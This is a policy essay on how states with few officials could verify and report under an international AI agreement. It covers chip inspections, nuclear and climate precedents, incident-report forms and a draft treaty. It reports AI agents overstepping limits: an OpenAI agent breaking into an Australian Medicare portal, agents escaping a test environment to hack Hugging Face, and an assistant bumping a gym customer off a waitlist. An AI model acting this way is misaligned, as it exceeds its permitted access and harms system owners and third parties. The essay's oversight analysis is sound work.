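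Evaluators also need to confirm that the model they test is the one the developer releases. Some chips can run a program in a sealed environment, where evaluators can test the model without copying it and the developer can't see the test questions. This environment could also confirm that the tested and released models match. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could protect the model and the test questions from a well-resourced government. They also warn that the science of evaluation is young, so evaluators might test the right model and still miss what makes it dangerous.

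The state where the site stands, which may have no engineers to offer, still has to supply several things that outsiders can't.

| Task | What the state has to supply | What outsiders can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding sites | Electricity records and building permits | Spot most sites above 10 megawatts that nobody is hiding |
| Accounting for chips | A legal right of entry, customs and company records | Collect sales records from chip makers and time signals from chips that support it |
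| Checking use | A right to read logs and attach sensors, and protection for whistleblowers | Very little |
| Evaluating models | A law requiring the developer to give access, and secure premises for the tests | Test the public version over the internet |

Researchers disagree about how soon the whole verification system could work. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that states cannot verify compliance with rules on data centre computations today, but would be able to after five years of serious effort. Their plan needs special verification hardware in data centres and a mutually trusted facility for sensitive calculations. Scher and Thiergart agree that most of the technology is years away, but think verification is probably feasible even if states need it very soon, because inspectors with enough physical access can often do without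 the technology.

Giving inspectors physical access should suit a state with few officials, because it requires only a law and someone to let them in, while technical verification requires engineers. But companies and powerful customers will object most to physical access. A small host state would then have to choose between complying with the agreement and keeping their investment.

### Who could do the work instead

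Rich countries are also considering handing some of this work to private companies. The White House has requested $450 million in 2027 for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American controls on chip exports. Avellar and Grunewald think even that would leave the bureau short of resources, so they propose that exporters and accredited private auditors do much of the checking. No accreditation system for such auditors exists yet.

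A state without a regulator could turn to four kinds of substitute, each of which has a price.

| Substitute | Price in sovereignty | Price in secrecy | Price in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| International inspectorate | Foreign officials enter private sites | Inspectors learn the size and layout of the site | Members must believe that no major power controls the inspectors |
| Chip maker or cloud company | A foreign company, answerable to its own government, watches local sites | The company gains a running record of its customers' activity | It earns money from the firms it would have to report |
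| Neighbouring state's institute | A nearby government gains influence over local industry | Business secrets may reach a competitor | The neighbour may be too hostile or too friendly |
| Remote observation | Nobody asks for the state's consent | Little, since pictures show only the outside | The state can't check an accusation unless it gets the pictures |

An international inspectorate is best suited to counting chips, because the job is the same everywhere and inspectors don't have to see any model. One full-time team could visit dozens of countries, since each would need only a week or two of inspection a year. The agreement could let a state reject individual inspectors, as nuclear safeguards do, but not inspection itself.

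Chip makers can do some things that no ministry can, such as matching serial numbers to sales or updating the software on a chip. But governments should be careful about relying on what the industry says is possible. The Semiconductor Industry Association told the US Congress that the chip tracking in a proposed Chip Security Act was "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports a congressman's claim that Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him it could do the tracking. The congressman is the only source for this, and Nvidia has not confirmed it.

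In November 2026 Congress was still negotiating the Chip Security Act as part of its annual defence bill. The act would let the US government choose among several methods, including inspections and location signals. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that it calls for "periodic" inspections, when they should be random or at very short notice. Whichever method the government chose, US law would require a way of checking chips in countries that had no vote on it. A small state might welcome the free information, but it should ask the US to share it.

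Brazil and Argentina provide a precedent for inspection by neighbours. Since the early 1990s, a joint agency has sent Brazilian inspectors to Argentine nuclear sites and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones, alongside international inspections. Both countries have nuclear experts. A similar arrangement between Singapore, which has an AI safety institute, and Malaysia would be harder because the two compete for data centres, and Malaysian companies might reasonably worry about what Singaporean inspectors would learn. An institute shared by several states, with inspectors from all of them, would reduce that worry.

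None of these substitutes can fine a company or cut off its electricity. Only the state where the company operates can do that lawfully, so it needs the legal power to act on findings and at least one official who can receive them.

### How nuclear safeguards use local record-keepers

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state without nuclear weapons has to have a national system to account for and control nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) relies on a national authority to record how much material each site holds and what enters or leaves, and to report this to the agency. IAEA inspectors check the authority's work by comparing its reports with the operator's books and measuring some of the material themselves, and they use cameras and seals to monitor the rest between visits. The IAEA then draws a conclusion about the state each year.

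IAEA safeguards take a lot of inspectors. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also trains weaker national authorities through its COMPASS programme. In the European Union, the regional body Euratom does much of the accounting for nuclear material, so even that work doesn't have to be done nationally.

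Chips are easier to account for than uranium in one respect, since each has its own serial number, while nuclear material often comes as powder or liquid that inspectors can measure only approximately. But a chip can be used in a violation without being moved, so the seals and cameras that show nuclear material is still in place could confirm where chips are but not how they are being used.

The IAEA's early inspections concentrated on facilities that governments had declared, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme before 1991. It has since considered everything it knows about a country, not only what the government declares. For some states, it now estimates how long each route to weapons material would take (IAEA, *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards*, 2025). It calls a route "near term" if it would take two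 years or less and "long term" if it would take at least five, and it checks the shorter routes more closely.

An AI inspectorate could rank states by how many months each would need to train a forbidden model. A country with a large stock of chips would get frequent visits, while one whose grid couldn't supply 10 megawatts to a single building might get none for years.

### When a state says it has nothing to inspect

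Most countries have little or no nuclear material, and in 1974 the IAEA published a standard exemption for them, the Small Quantities Protocol. A state qualified if it stayed below limits such as ten tonnes of natural uranium and had no nuclear material in a facility such as a reactor. The protocol suspended most of the detailed safeguards, so the state did not have to submit an initial report on its material, and the IAEA lost its right to verify anything there.

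The IAEA therefore had to take a state's word that it had nothing to inspect. A government could also build a reactor and keep the exemption until the fuel arrived. According to VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, the agency pointed out these problems in a report for 2003. Arms Control Today reported that the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, preferred to abolish the protocol and have the exempt states submit regular accounts and accept routine inspections.

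On 20 September 2005, the IAEA's board chose a milder reform, set out in the agency's *Revision of the Standardized Text of the "Small Quantities Protocol"* (2006). A state that has a nuclear facility or has decided to build one no longer qualifies for the exemption. Exempt states must submit an initial report and tell the IAEA as soon as they decide to build a facility, and the agency may inspect them. They can still combine their routine reports into one annual report.

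The board could change the standard text, but each existing agreement changed only when the state consented. By June 2025, nearly 20 years later, 86 states had the revised protocol in force and 13 still had the old one. Saudi Arabia, which was building its first research reactor, had given up the old protocol only the previous year. The IAEA now refuses to draw any conclusion about states that still have the old protocol. It reports that it reached conclusions on 175 of 190 states for 2024 and that the other 15 all had the old protocol.

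An AI agreement could make the same mistake by exempting every state that says it has no large data centres. Requiring those states only to confirm this once a year would save them a good deal of work, but the agreement should preserve the right to inspect them. They should also have to give notice when they approve a data centre site or a large power connection, because once the chips arrive, the site could be weeks from training a model. These terms, like the definition of a serious incident, should go in an annex that members can amend by vote.

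The size limit would be harder to set than in the nuclear case. A state with the protocol may have up to one kilogram of plutonium, well below the eight kilograms that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb. Unlike the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb, the computing needed to train a given AI model falls each year. On the trend that MIRI's researchers use, a 1.1-megawatt site could in two years train a model that takes a 10-megawatt site today. An exemption for states with no site above 10 megawatts would be easy to check by satellite at first, but as members lowered the limit to keep up, they would have to rely more on chip sales records and inspections.

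### A 50-megawatt site and three officials

Velmora is an invented state where three officials handle all digital matters. A foreign company runs a 50-megawatt data centre there and rents computing power to customers abroad. Suppose Velmora belongs to an agreement that requires approval for any training run above 10²⁵ operations, the threshold used in the EU's AI Act.

Fifty megawatts could power about 50,000 H100s at the ratio given by Koopmanschap and Barten. Those chips could perform 10²⁵ operations in a little over two days at the speeds given in MIRI's draft treaty. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a modern site could be faster. The timetable below is illustrative and assumes that Velmora already has a law letting inspectors in.

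| Day | Step | Who does it | Velmora's officials spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Notice cooling equipment on a satellite picture | Secretariat | Nothing |
| 14 | Get power, land and company records | Velmora | 6 working days |
| 30 | List the chips sold to the operator | Chip maker | 1 day |
| 45 | Check a sample of chips and interview staff | International inspectors | 6 days |
| 75 | Compare the operator's log with contracts and power records | Neighbour's institute | 4 days |
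| 90 | Send a first finding and receive Velmora's reply | Secretariat and Velmora | 5 days |
| 120 | Review missing records and issue a final finding | Secretariat and neighbour's institute | 3 days |

The officials spend 25 working days on the case, about a tenth of their combined time over four months. They spend most of those days writing letters and accompanying visitors.

The satellite picture shows that the building is probably a data centre. The power company's records show an average load of 43 megawatts, day and night, which would also fit a cryptocurrency mine. The chip maker rules that out by reporting that it sold the operator 40,000 H100s. Those chips would draw about 40 megawatts, and cooling could explain the rest, so little electricity is left to run thousands of undeclared chips at full power.

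The inspectors can check a random sample of 300 chips instead of all 40,000. If 1 percent of the chips were missing, the sample would include at least one missing chip about 95 percent of the time. At three minutes a chip, two inspectors could check the sample in a day. They find every sampled chip where the records say it should be.

Checking how the chips are used is much harder. Over 90 days, 40,000 chips provide 86.4 million hours of chip time. The auditors match 95 percent of it to customers' contracts. The unexplained 5 percent is 4.3 million hours, enough for about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, and could include a forbidden run. The auditors therefore first find that Velmora's site and chips match the records, and they reach no conclusion about use.

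Two customers then send missing records, which reduces the gap to 2 percent. That leaves room for only about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, below the limit. The threshold in the agreement largely determines how good the books have to be:

| Runs that need approval | Largest gap that rules out a hidden run |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ operations | 0.3% |
| Above 10²⁵ operations | 3.2% |
| Above 10²⁶ operations | 32% |

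The auditors would have to carry unexplained hours forward, because a run can continue from one quarter into the next. They would also have to rely on customers' statements about how the matched hours were used. In their final finding, they should therefore state that they saw no sign of a run above the limit, and that this depends on customer statements nobody has tested by measurement. Sensors like the one Kimpson tested could eventually provide those measurements.

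Without an access law, the process would stop at day 30, and the only evidence would be a picture, some bills and a list of chips. Velmora could avoid waiting for parliament to pass such a law by making consent to inspection a condition of the site's operating permit or electricity contract. Governments can often do this under existing powers. If the company still refused, the state could threaten to cut off its electricity.

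Baker and colleagues note that members could presume that a party refusing to cooperate has something to hide, as in nuclear non-proliferation. That presumption would be reasonable for an operator that refuses access, but unfair to a government that had asked parliament for an access law and was still waiting for the vote.

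## What states with few officials can report

Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, but they will learn that a chatbot has given dangerous medical advice in a clinic in another country only if someone reports it. Governments, including some with very few officials to write reports, have long reported on themselves under weapons and climate agreements. Participation has ranged from nearly every state to fewer than half, and many reports were inaccurate or went unread.

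### One report to the Security Council

Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires every state to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists, asked governments in 2004 to report within six months on what they had done. By 2006, 129 had reported, and most of those that had not were in Africa, the Caribbean and the South Pacific. The total rose to 155 by 2008 and 176 by 2016. The 1540 Committee (2025), which oversees the resolution for the Council, put it at 185, with eight states still to report.

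The total is high partly because a single report is enough, however old. The committee also runs workshops and trains national contact points. Reminders alone no longer seem to work, since the Council urged the remaining states in 2022 to file and eight still hadn't three years later.

The committee's experts use the reports to fill in a matrix for each state, with more than 300 entries such as whether transporting a biological weapon is a crime. They also use published laws, so they can fill in much of the matrix for a state that has never reported. But an entry usually shows only that a law exists. Despite the reporting, states had left more than half of their obligations unmet.

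A state can also ask for help through the committee, which passes the request to governments and organisations that might provide it, though none of them has to. According to the United Nations, the committee had 33 requests from 24 states, but that total doesn't show how many were met. The committee is also short of staff. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, reports that it has had vacancies among its experts, and that the United States gave the committee's annual briefing in March 2026 because the Council had not yet appointed a chair.

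### Yearly declarations on biology

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans these weapons but has no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange yearly declarations on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. A state with nothing to declare can tick a box to say so.

Even so, only about 70 of some 165 members filed anything in a typical year of the early 2010s, and European members filed far more often than African ones. *BWC Confidence Building Measures* reports that the share did not pass half until 2021, and that members still disagree about whether filing is required or only encouraged. By then the treaty's small support unit had moved the forms online and published guides, which may explain part of the rise. The Covid-19 pandemic may also have made governments take biology more seriously.

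The declarations have sometimes been badly misleading. The Soviet Union filed them in the late 1980s while secretly running the world's largest biological weapons programme. Nobody is formally responsible for compiling or summarising the declarations, and the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *CBM Report Submissions* page makes them public only where the state agrees. An official with many other duties has little reason to spend a week on a form that perhaps nobody will read.

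### Climate reports with lighter rules

The Paris Agreement on climate change requires countries to report every two years, and the first reports were due at the end of 2024. But the least developed countries and small island states may report when they choose. Other developing countries can follow lighter rules if they lack capacity, such as covering three greenhouse gases instead of seven and leaving out most years before 2020.

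A state that uses a lighter rule has to say what prevents it from following the full one and when it expects to comply. The state chooses this date, and the experts who review its report may not question the date or whether the state lacks capacity. This avoids a humiliating argument with a weak ministry, but it also protects a government that could follow the full rule but prefers not to.

The Global Environment Facility, an international fund, offers developing countries roughly half a million dollars for each report. Fewer than half of the agreement's members had filed by the first deadline. Nearly all the rich members filed around that time, while most developing ones were late. The money and lighter rules may still have helped, since only about ten developing countries met the 2014 deadline for an earlier kind of climate report. Governments often spend such grants on consultants who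 leave when the report is finished, whereas the ozone fund pays for an office that keeps running from year to year.

Accuracy has also been a problem in countries' emissions reports to the UN. In 2021 the Washington Post compared these reports with independent estimates and found a gap of at least 8.5 billion tonnes a year. Malaysia's figures implied that its forests absorbed carbon four times as fast as similar forests in Indonesia. Much of the gap came from rules on counting forests and land, so a government could follow the rules and still give a misleading total.

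Governments don't always submit compulsory reports. Dai's *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes* (2002) cites figures from 1992, when 59 of 113 members of the main treaty on civil and political rights were up to date with their reports, as were 46 of 116 members of the companion treaty on economic and social rights. The International Labour Organization (ILO), by contrast, has received over 80 percent of the reports due in every year outside the Second World War. Its staff read the reports, and unions and employers can dispute what a government says. The ILO and the ozone agreement differ from the other systems in many ways, but in both a government can expect somebody to notice a missing report.

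### Who can notice a violation cheaply

Dai's main argument is that agreements don't have to get their information from the governments that might be breaking them. The people harmed by a violation will often notice it with little extra effort. This works only if the victims can see both the harm and who caused it, and their own government wants to protect them.

| | Victims can see the harm and its source | Victims can't |
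|---|---|---|
| **Their government wants to protect them** | Trade: exporters notice a barrier and their government complains | Nuclear weapons: international inspectors look |
| **Their government doesn't** | Human rights: victims and campaign groups speak out | Many environmental agreements: campaign groups investigate |

Dai borrows the idea from research on the US Congress, which relies on complaints from citizens and interest groups so that it doesn't have to watch every agency. That research compares these complaints to fire alarms and routine inspection to police patrols.

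The arrangement has drawbacks for those who report violations. Someone who reports abuse by the police may suffer more of it, and a company that documents a trade barrier bears the whole expense while its competitors share the benefit. Dai explains which arrangements are likely to be cheap enough for states to adopt, but doesn't claim that they catch the most violations.

AI harms fall into different parts of this table. Suppose a health chatbot in Sierra Leone recommends the wrong dose of a drug when people ask in Krio, the country's most widely spoken language. A nurse who knows the correct dose can see the mistake and the name of the app. The developer may have tested the model only in English, and would have trouble finding the failure in its records without knowing what to look for. The health ministry has a strong incentive to pass the complaint on, so this case resembles trade.

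People can notice other harms without knowing that an AI caused them. Australia's cyber intelligence agency reports that in August 2026 an AI assistant broke the rules of an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes early and removed another customer from a waiting list (ASD, 2026). That customer could notice the missing place without suspecting an AI. Similarly, fraud victims may know they were deceived without knowing that a model generated the caller's voice. Skipped safety tests may cause no visible harm, so finding them takes inspectors.

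A government may also be reluctant to report harm because it caused the harm itself, for example by using a faulty model to cut people off from benefits, or because it wants to attract the developer's next data centre. This is another reason for the secretariat to accept complaints directly, including from nurses and journalists.

Reports from victims would still be weaker evidence of a violation under an AI agreement than under a trade agreement. A new tariff may itself break the rules, but a chatbot can give bad advice in Krio even after passing every required test. The nurse's report would give the secretariat a reason to ask which languages the developer tested, and only the answer could show whether anyone had broken a rule.

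### What Australia could not see

Australia has an AI safety institute and a well-regarded cyber agency, yet an AI agent entered one of its government websites without officials noticing. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament.

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of internal program files, listed others and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

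| Period | Length | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | Apparently nobody |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | OpenAI, then Services Australia, then the cyber agency |

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. It took another month to notify Services Australia, which runs the portal, and emailed an address meant for tips from the public. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and Australia's own AI Safety Institute learned of the breach only after nine days.

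About nine tenths of the three-month delay came before the Australian government had received anything, so a treaty deadline for Australia could have shortened only the last nine days. If Australia had been given two weeks from when the agent entered the portal, it would have missed the deadline before it could have known there was anything to report. An agreement should count a state's deadline from when its officials learn of an incident, and a developer's from when its staff do. A developer that doesn't look for incidents would still never be late, so host states would also have to require developers to monitor their agents.

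In another case that summer, the victim noticed first. OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the attack and announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent was behind it, and OpenAI confirmed five days later that the agents were its own. According to sources cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, OpenAI had noticed only well after the threat was contained. Hugging Face has skilled security staff, but a three-person ministry would more likely resemble Services Australia.

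Australia plans a regulator that could fine companies for failing to notify it "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The country's professional body for technology workers asked in response where the government would find people to investigate incidents. This is a fair question, and most user states would find it much harder than Australia to recruit those people. A small country could copy the law but might be unable to collect the fines, as Italy was with Clearview AI.

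### Reports from states and from companies

Companies could instead report directly to the secretariat. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats (2025)* proposes that AI companies decide in advance which events count as incidents, promptly notify a government agency when one occurs, and improve their security afterwards. It follows American rules for aviation, nuclear power and research on dangerous organisms, which let the government punish companies that don't report incidents. A secretariat couldn't punish companies, so host states would have to require reporting in their own laws.

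Those laws would need a broader definition than the ones American states have adopted. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which share a definition with four categories of incident. Three require actual harm, such as injury or very large losses. The fourth requires a model to have deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably didn't have to report the Hugging Face attack. The Medicare breach, which caused little direct damage, might not have to be reported under these state laws either. Arnold and Llerena object that nobody can judge deception or future risk without the facts that a report is supposed to provide.

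Developers and user states would know different things about the same incident:

| | Report from the developer | Report from the affected state |
|---|---|---|
| What it can show | Which model acted, on what instructions, and where else it did the same | Who suffered, in what language and with what consequences |
| What it is likely to miss | Harm that left no trace in the company's records | Harm whose source is unclear, or that nobody has noticed |
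| Reason to stay silent | Bad publicity, lawsuits, a delayed release | Embarrassment, or fear of losing access or investment |
| Who can compel it | The host state | Other members, by pressure or loss of benefits |

A state with both sets of reports can also estimate how many incidents are missing from both. Suppose that in one year developers report 40 incidents in a country, its own office reports 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The developers reported 12 of the office's 30, or 40 percent. If they also reported 40 percent of all incidents, there were about 100. The two lists together contain 58, so about 42 went unreported. The true number is probably higher, because conspicuous incidents are more likely to appear on both lists.

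Developers should send their reports to the secretariat, the affected state and their own government at the same time. Otherwise the host government could withhold a warning that embarrassed one of its companies, despite promises like the rapid alerts in the Paris Declaration. A host government could ask to withhold technical details that would help an attacker, but not the fact that a particular system had been breached. The secretariat would keep a current list of emergency contacts so that no developer had to send a warning to a public mailbox.

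Companies will share more if they trust the secretariat to protect their secrets. Arnold and Llerena point out that the EU's AI Act allows information sharing with other countries under confidentiality agreements. A small state would struggle to negotiate such an agreement with every host, but the secretariat could negotiate one set of terms for all its members.

### A report that three officials could file

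The form below has ten fields. The right-hand column shows how an official might have completed it for the Medicare breach once the main facts were known. The last two answers are invented.

| Field | What it is for | The Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| Contact, reachable day and night | Lets the secretariat call back | Services Australia's security team |
| Date of the incident, and date officials learned of it | Separates slow detection from slow reporting | 19 June; 11 September |
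| What happened, in 100 words, in any language | Gives the facts without a technical diagnosis | An AI agent entered a statistics portal without a password and read internal files |
| Who was affected | Shows how urgent the case is | One agency; no patients, as far as is known |
| Product and developer, or "unknown" | Tells the secretariat whom to ask and which other reports may match | An unreleased OpenAI model |
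| Place and language of use | Reveals failures concentrated in one language | A government website, in English |
| Is it still happening? | Shows whether other members need a warning today | No sign of it |
| Evidence kept | Lets an expert investigate later | OpenAI's email |
| Help wanted | Makes a separate request for assistance unnecessary | A full record of what the agent did |
| Who may see the report | Lets a state warn others without publishing everything | All members |

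The form leaves out questions about how severe the incident was, what caused it and whether the model deceived anyone. A small office would often have to guess the answers, and an official who is afraid of guessing wrong may not file at all. The secretariat can classify the report, translate it and ask the developer the harder questions. An official should be able to send the first version within three days of learning about an incident, with blanks where necessary, and correct it within a month.

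Members would also need to file a short return each year, because otherwise the secretariat couldn't tell whether nothing had happened or nobody was paying attention. The return should give the number of complaints about AI that the office received and the number it passed on, because a "nothing to report" box is too easy to tick without checking. If the office in a country of 20 million people received no complaints all year, it probably has no phone number that the public knows, and the secretariat could offer to help set one up.

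The work should be manageable. If the office receives 200 complaints a year and spends 15 minutes on each, that takes 50 hours. Twenty incident reports at two hours each take another 40, and the yearly return might take ten. The total is 100 hours, or two and a half weeks of one official's time. A major attack would take far longer, but most of that time would go to responding to it, not filling in the form.

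Small offices know which questions they can't answer, so they should try out the form before members adopt it. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), by Rebecca Finlay and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, proposes a trust fund to help poorer governments take part in AI negotiations. The fund could also pay for these trials.

The secretariat would have to acknowledge each report within a day, tell the office how the developer responded, and warn any other country where the same product is in use. If a nurse's complaint about a Krio chatbot leads to a corrected model, the ministry has a good reason to send in the next complaint.

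## An example agreement with duties for three kinds of state

The World Trade Organization's Trade Facilitation Agreement is the best precedent for duties that depend on a state's capacity. It commits members to faster and simpler customs procedures, such as publishing their rules online and letting traders submit all their documents through a single office. It took effect in February 2017, and 162 of the WTO's 166 members have ratified it. Freight News' *Members discuss proposals under 2026 review of Trade Facilitation Agreement* (2026) describes it as the first WTO agreement in which developing countries set their own timetables.

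An AI agreement could copy much of this, but it could not let states postpone every duty, because an untested frontier model can hurt people anywhere, while slow customs processing mostly hurts the country that has it.

### How the customs agreement works

The agreement contains 238 separate commitments, by the count of Hillberry and Zurita (2021), in *A Cross-country Assessment of Commitment Behavior in the Trade Facilitation Agreement*. A developing country puts each one into one of three categories:

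- Category A: the country carries out the measure as soon as the agreement takes effect, or a year later if it is one of the least developed.
- Category B: the country carries it out after a delay, on a date it chooses.
- Category C: the country carries it out after a delay and with help. It names a date and the help it needs.

The country sends its lists to the WTO committee that oversees the agreement. For category C, it later reports what it has arranged with donors and confirms a final date. Rich members promise to support this work, but only on terms that both sides accept, so no country has a right to a particular sum.

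If the help does not arrive, the country can ask for more time. The first extension is automatic if it is no longer than 18 months, or three years for the least developed countries. The committee decides on any longer or later extension. If it refuses and the country still cannot comply with a category C measure, five independent experts study the case and advise the committee. Other members cannot bring a legal case over the measure in the meantime. None of these steps guarantees that the country will get help. By February 2026 members had made 364 requests for extensions, three quarters of them for category C measures, according to Freight News' *Members advance work on 2026 review of Trade Facilitation Agreement* (2026).

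By members' own reports, implementation has gone well. The WTO's *Members finish review of Trade Facilitation Agreement, agree steps to boost implementation* (2026) puts the share of commitments reported as implemented at 89.6 percent, up from 71.6 percent at the end of 2021. Among the least developed members, the share rose from 34.2 to 72.3 percent.

Practice at the border lags behind these reports. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, compared them with detailed assessments in 26 developing countries. Its *Status and Outlook for National Trade Facilitation Committees* (2026) found that 89 percent of the commitments did not match what the country had reported, and that in 77 percent of cases the country had done less than it said. UNCTAD promotes the monitoring tool that supplied the data, and the 26 countries may not be typical, but neither fact easily explains so wide a gap. An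 AI secretariat that counted ministries' own claims of progress would probably be misled in the same way.

The help has also been poorly matched to need. Donors made $843 million available between 2018 and 2023, and by 2023, 95 members had put 1,160 measures in category C. But the Trade Facilitation Agreement Facility's *Existing Gaps in Technical Assistance With Regard to Implementation of the TFA* (2024) found no evident link between the number of measures a country needed help with and the number of aid arrangements it had. Kenya had eight arrangements, Sierra Leone had one and Chad had none. Indonesia had eight, though it had not asked for help with any measures. These figures count projects rather than money, so Sierra Leone's one project could be large. Donors also tended to repeat projects they already knew how to run, which left some parts of the agreement with almost no support.

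Countries have a reason to implement this trade agreement even when nobody helps or threatens them. Some report cutting border crossing times from 72 hours to 30 minutes, and UNCTAD cites an estimate that the agreement has lowered trade costs by 1.5 to 4 percent on average. An AI agreement also offers a user state some benefits, such as warnings about faulty products, but it offers a host state much less in return for delaying a valuable model.

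### A small illustrative agreement

The draft below is an illustration, and no government has proposed it. Its numbers are assumptions that would belong in an annex.

1. Each January the secretariat places every member in one or more of three groups, using chip sales, customs and electricity records. A member in two groups has both sets of duties.
2. Years count from the day a state joins. A member can postpone a year-three or year-six duty once, by up to two years. Hosts cannot postpone inspection or model testing.
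3. A member can say that it needs help with a duty. Secretariat staff then do the work, with the same access as national officials, while they train their replacements. This lasts at most four years unless members vote to extend it.
4. A member becomes a host when it approves a site for more than 1,000 H100s or equivalent chips, or when one operator there owns that many. The new chips stay switched off until inspectors have access. The host's year-one duties start immediately, and its year-three duties start a year later.
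5. A member becomes a transit state when more than 1,000 such chips pass through it in a year, or when its companies resell more than a million hours of chip time.
6. Members keep a new frontier model off their markets until approved outside testers have reported on it.
7. If a member misses a duty, the secretariat asks why, offers help and sets a new date. If the member misses that date too, an independent panel publishes a finding. It can then suspend a user state's vote, chip sales to a transit state, or market access for a host's new models.

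| Duty | Host state | Transit state | User state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact point | Year 1: a desk staffed day and night | Year 1: an official on call | Year 1: an official on call, or a desk shared with neighbours |
| Law | Year 1: permits for sites require inspection and testing. Year 3: power to fine developers and stop a release | Year 1: licences for re-exporting chips. Year 3: resellers must identify customers | Year 3: power to demand records from AI suppliers. Year 6: power to suspend a service |
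| Chip and site records | Year 1: a list of sites and owners. Year 3: chip counts and use, every quarter | Year 1: chips entering and leaving. Year 3: hours resold. Year 6: final customers | Year 1: a yearly statement that no site qualifies, and notice of any planned site |
| Inspection access | Year 1: at a week's notice. Year 3: at a day's notice | Year 1: warehouses. Year 3: resellers' books | Year 1: at two weeks' notice, if the secretariat asks |
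| Model testing | Year 1: outside testers, before release. Year 3: officials who can judge the reports. Year 6: officials who repeat some tests | None | Year 3: test questions in one local language. Year 6: results checked before the government buys a model |
| Incident reports | Year 1: developers report within three days. Year 3: officials check how developers look for incidents | Year 1: the short form. Year 3: missing chips reported too | Year 1: the short form and a yearly return. Year 3: a public complaints line |

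Incident reports from transit and user states would use the ten-field form that three officials could manage.

Unlike the customs agreement, the draft classifies states by the machines on their territory, not by their wealth or their own view of their capacity. A poor country that approves a large data centre becomes a host before the chips arrive, a rule based on the lesson of the nuclear Small Quantities Protocol. Inspections also continue when a country asks for help, with someone else inspecting the site while the country trains its own inspectors.

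At the speeds in MIRI's draft treaty, 1,000 H100s would take about 117 days to perform 10²⁵ operations, so a run of that size could show up in quarterly records before it finished. Most African members have far fewer chips than this and would start as user states. As training became more efficient, the limit would have to fall, and more of these members would become hosts.

### What existing bodies could take on

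A desk staffed around the clock takes about five people, since a year has 8,760 hours and a full-time employee works perhaps 1,700 of them. A host state can staff one, but a ministry with three officials for all digital matters cannot, so the draft requires user states only to have someone on call.

Outside testing before release is feasible if states share the work. Suppose developers release 30 frontier models a year and each test takes six people four weeks. Testing them all would take 720 person-weeks a year, or about 16 full-time testers worldwide.

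The international network of AI safety institutes, which began work in 2024, is the natural place to look for them. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators in July 2026. The guidance covers matters such as choosing tests, drawing out what a model can do and making results comparable. The draft could use it to define what counts as a test.

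But the network shares methods and has no authority to approve or block a model. It has also dropped "safety" from its name. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the change as a renewed focus on measurement. China is not a member. It would be very unlikely to accept the network's members as the only approved testers, because an American commerce secretary launched the network and CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) recommended it to Washington partly as a way to extend US leadership. The draft would therefore also need testers from outside the network.

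*Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) argues that overlapping networks of existing bodies can adapt to AI faster than one central authority. That seems right for testing methods, which change every few months. Networks work less well for inspections, because a loose network cannot make a host open a data centre.

Kenya is a good test of the draft's duties for user states. It belongs to the network, and its data protection commissioner has already shown, with Worldcoin, that it can stop a foreign company. Kenya could name a contact and file incident reports now, but putting the required law in place would take longer. The International Science Council (2026) notes that Kenya has no dedicated AI law and relies on its Data Protection Act of 2019. That act does not clearly let an official demand a model's safety tests. Foreign grants and multinational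 companies provide most of the money for AI research in Kenya, so test questions in Swahili would probably need outside funding too.

Such questions needn't be burdensome. AISI says France's evaluation institute advises testers with few resources to ask first which decision a test will inform, and to begin with light tests. A Kenyan official who spent an hour checking the Swahili answers of each of 30 models a year would need 30 hours.

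Officials have less time than this suggests, because they also work on other initiatives. Capital FM Kenya's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) reports that Kenya is working with Australia, the United Kingdom and others on a separate AI safety declaration, with children's safety as a particular concern. *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that Kenya signed a cooperation declaration with Anthropic the same month, days after the company had named Kenya in a report on threats. Direct contact with a developer could bring Kenya warnings sooner than any treaty would, but it could also make officials reluctant to file a complaint against a partner.

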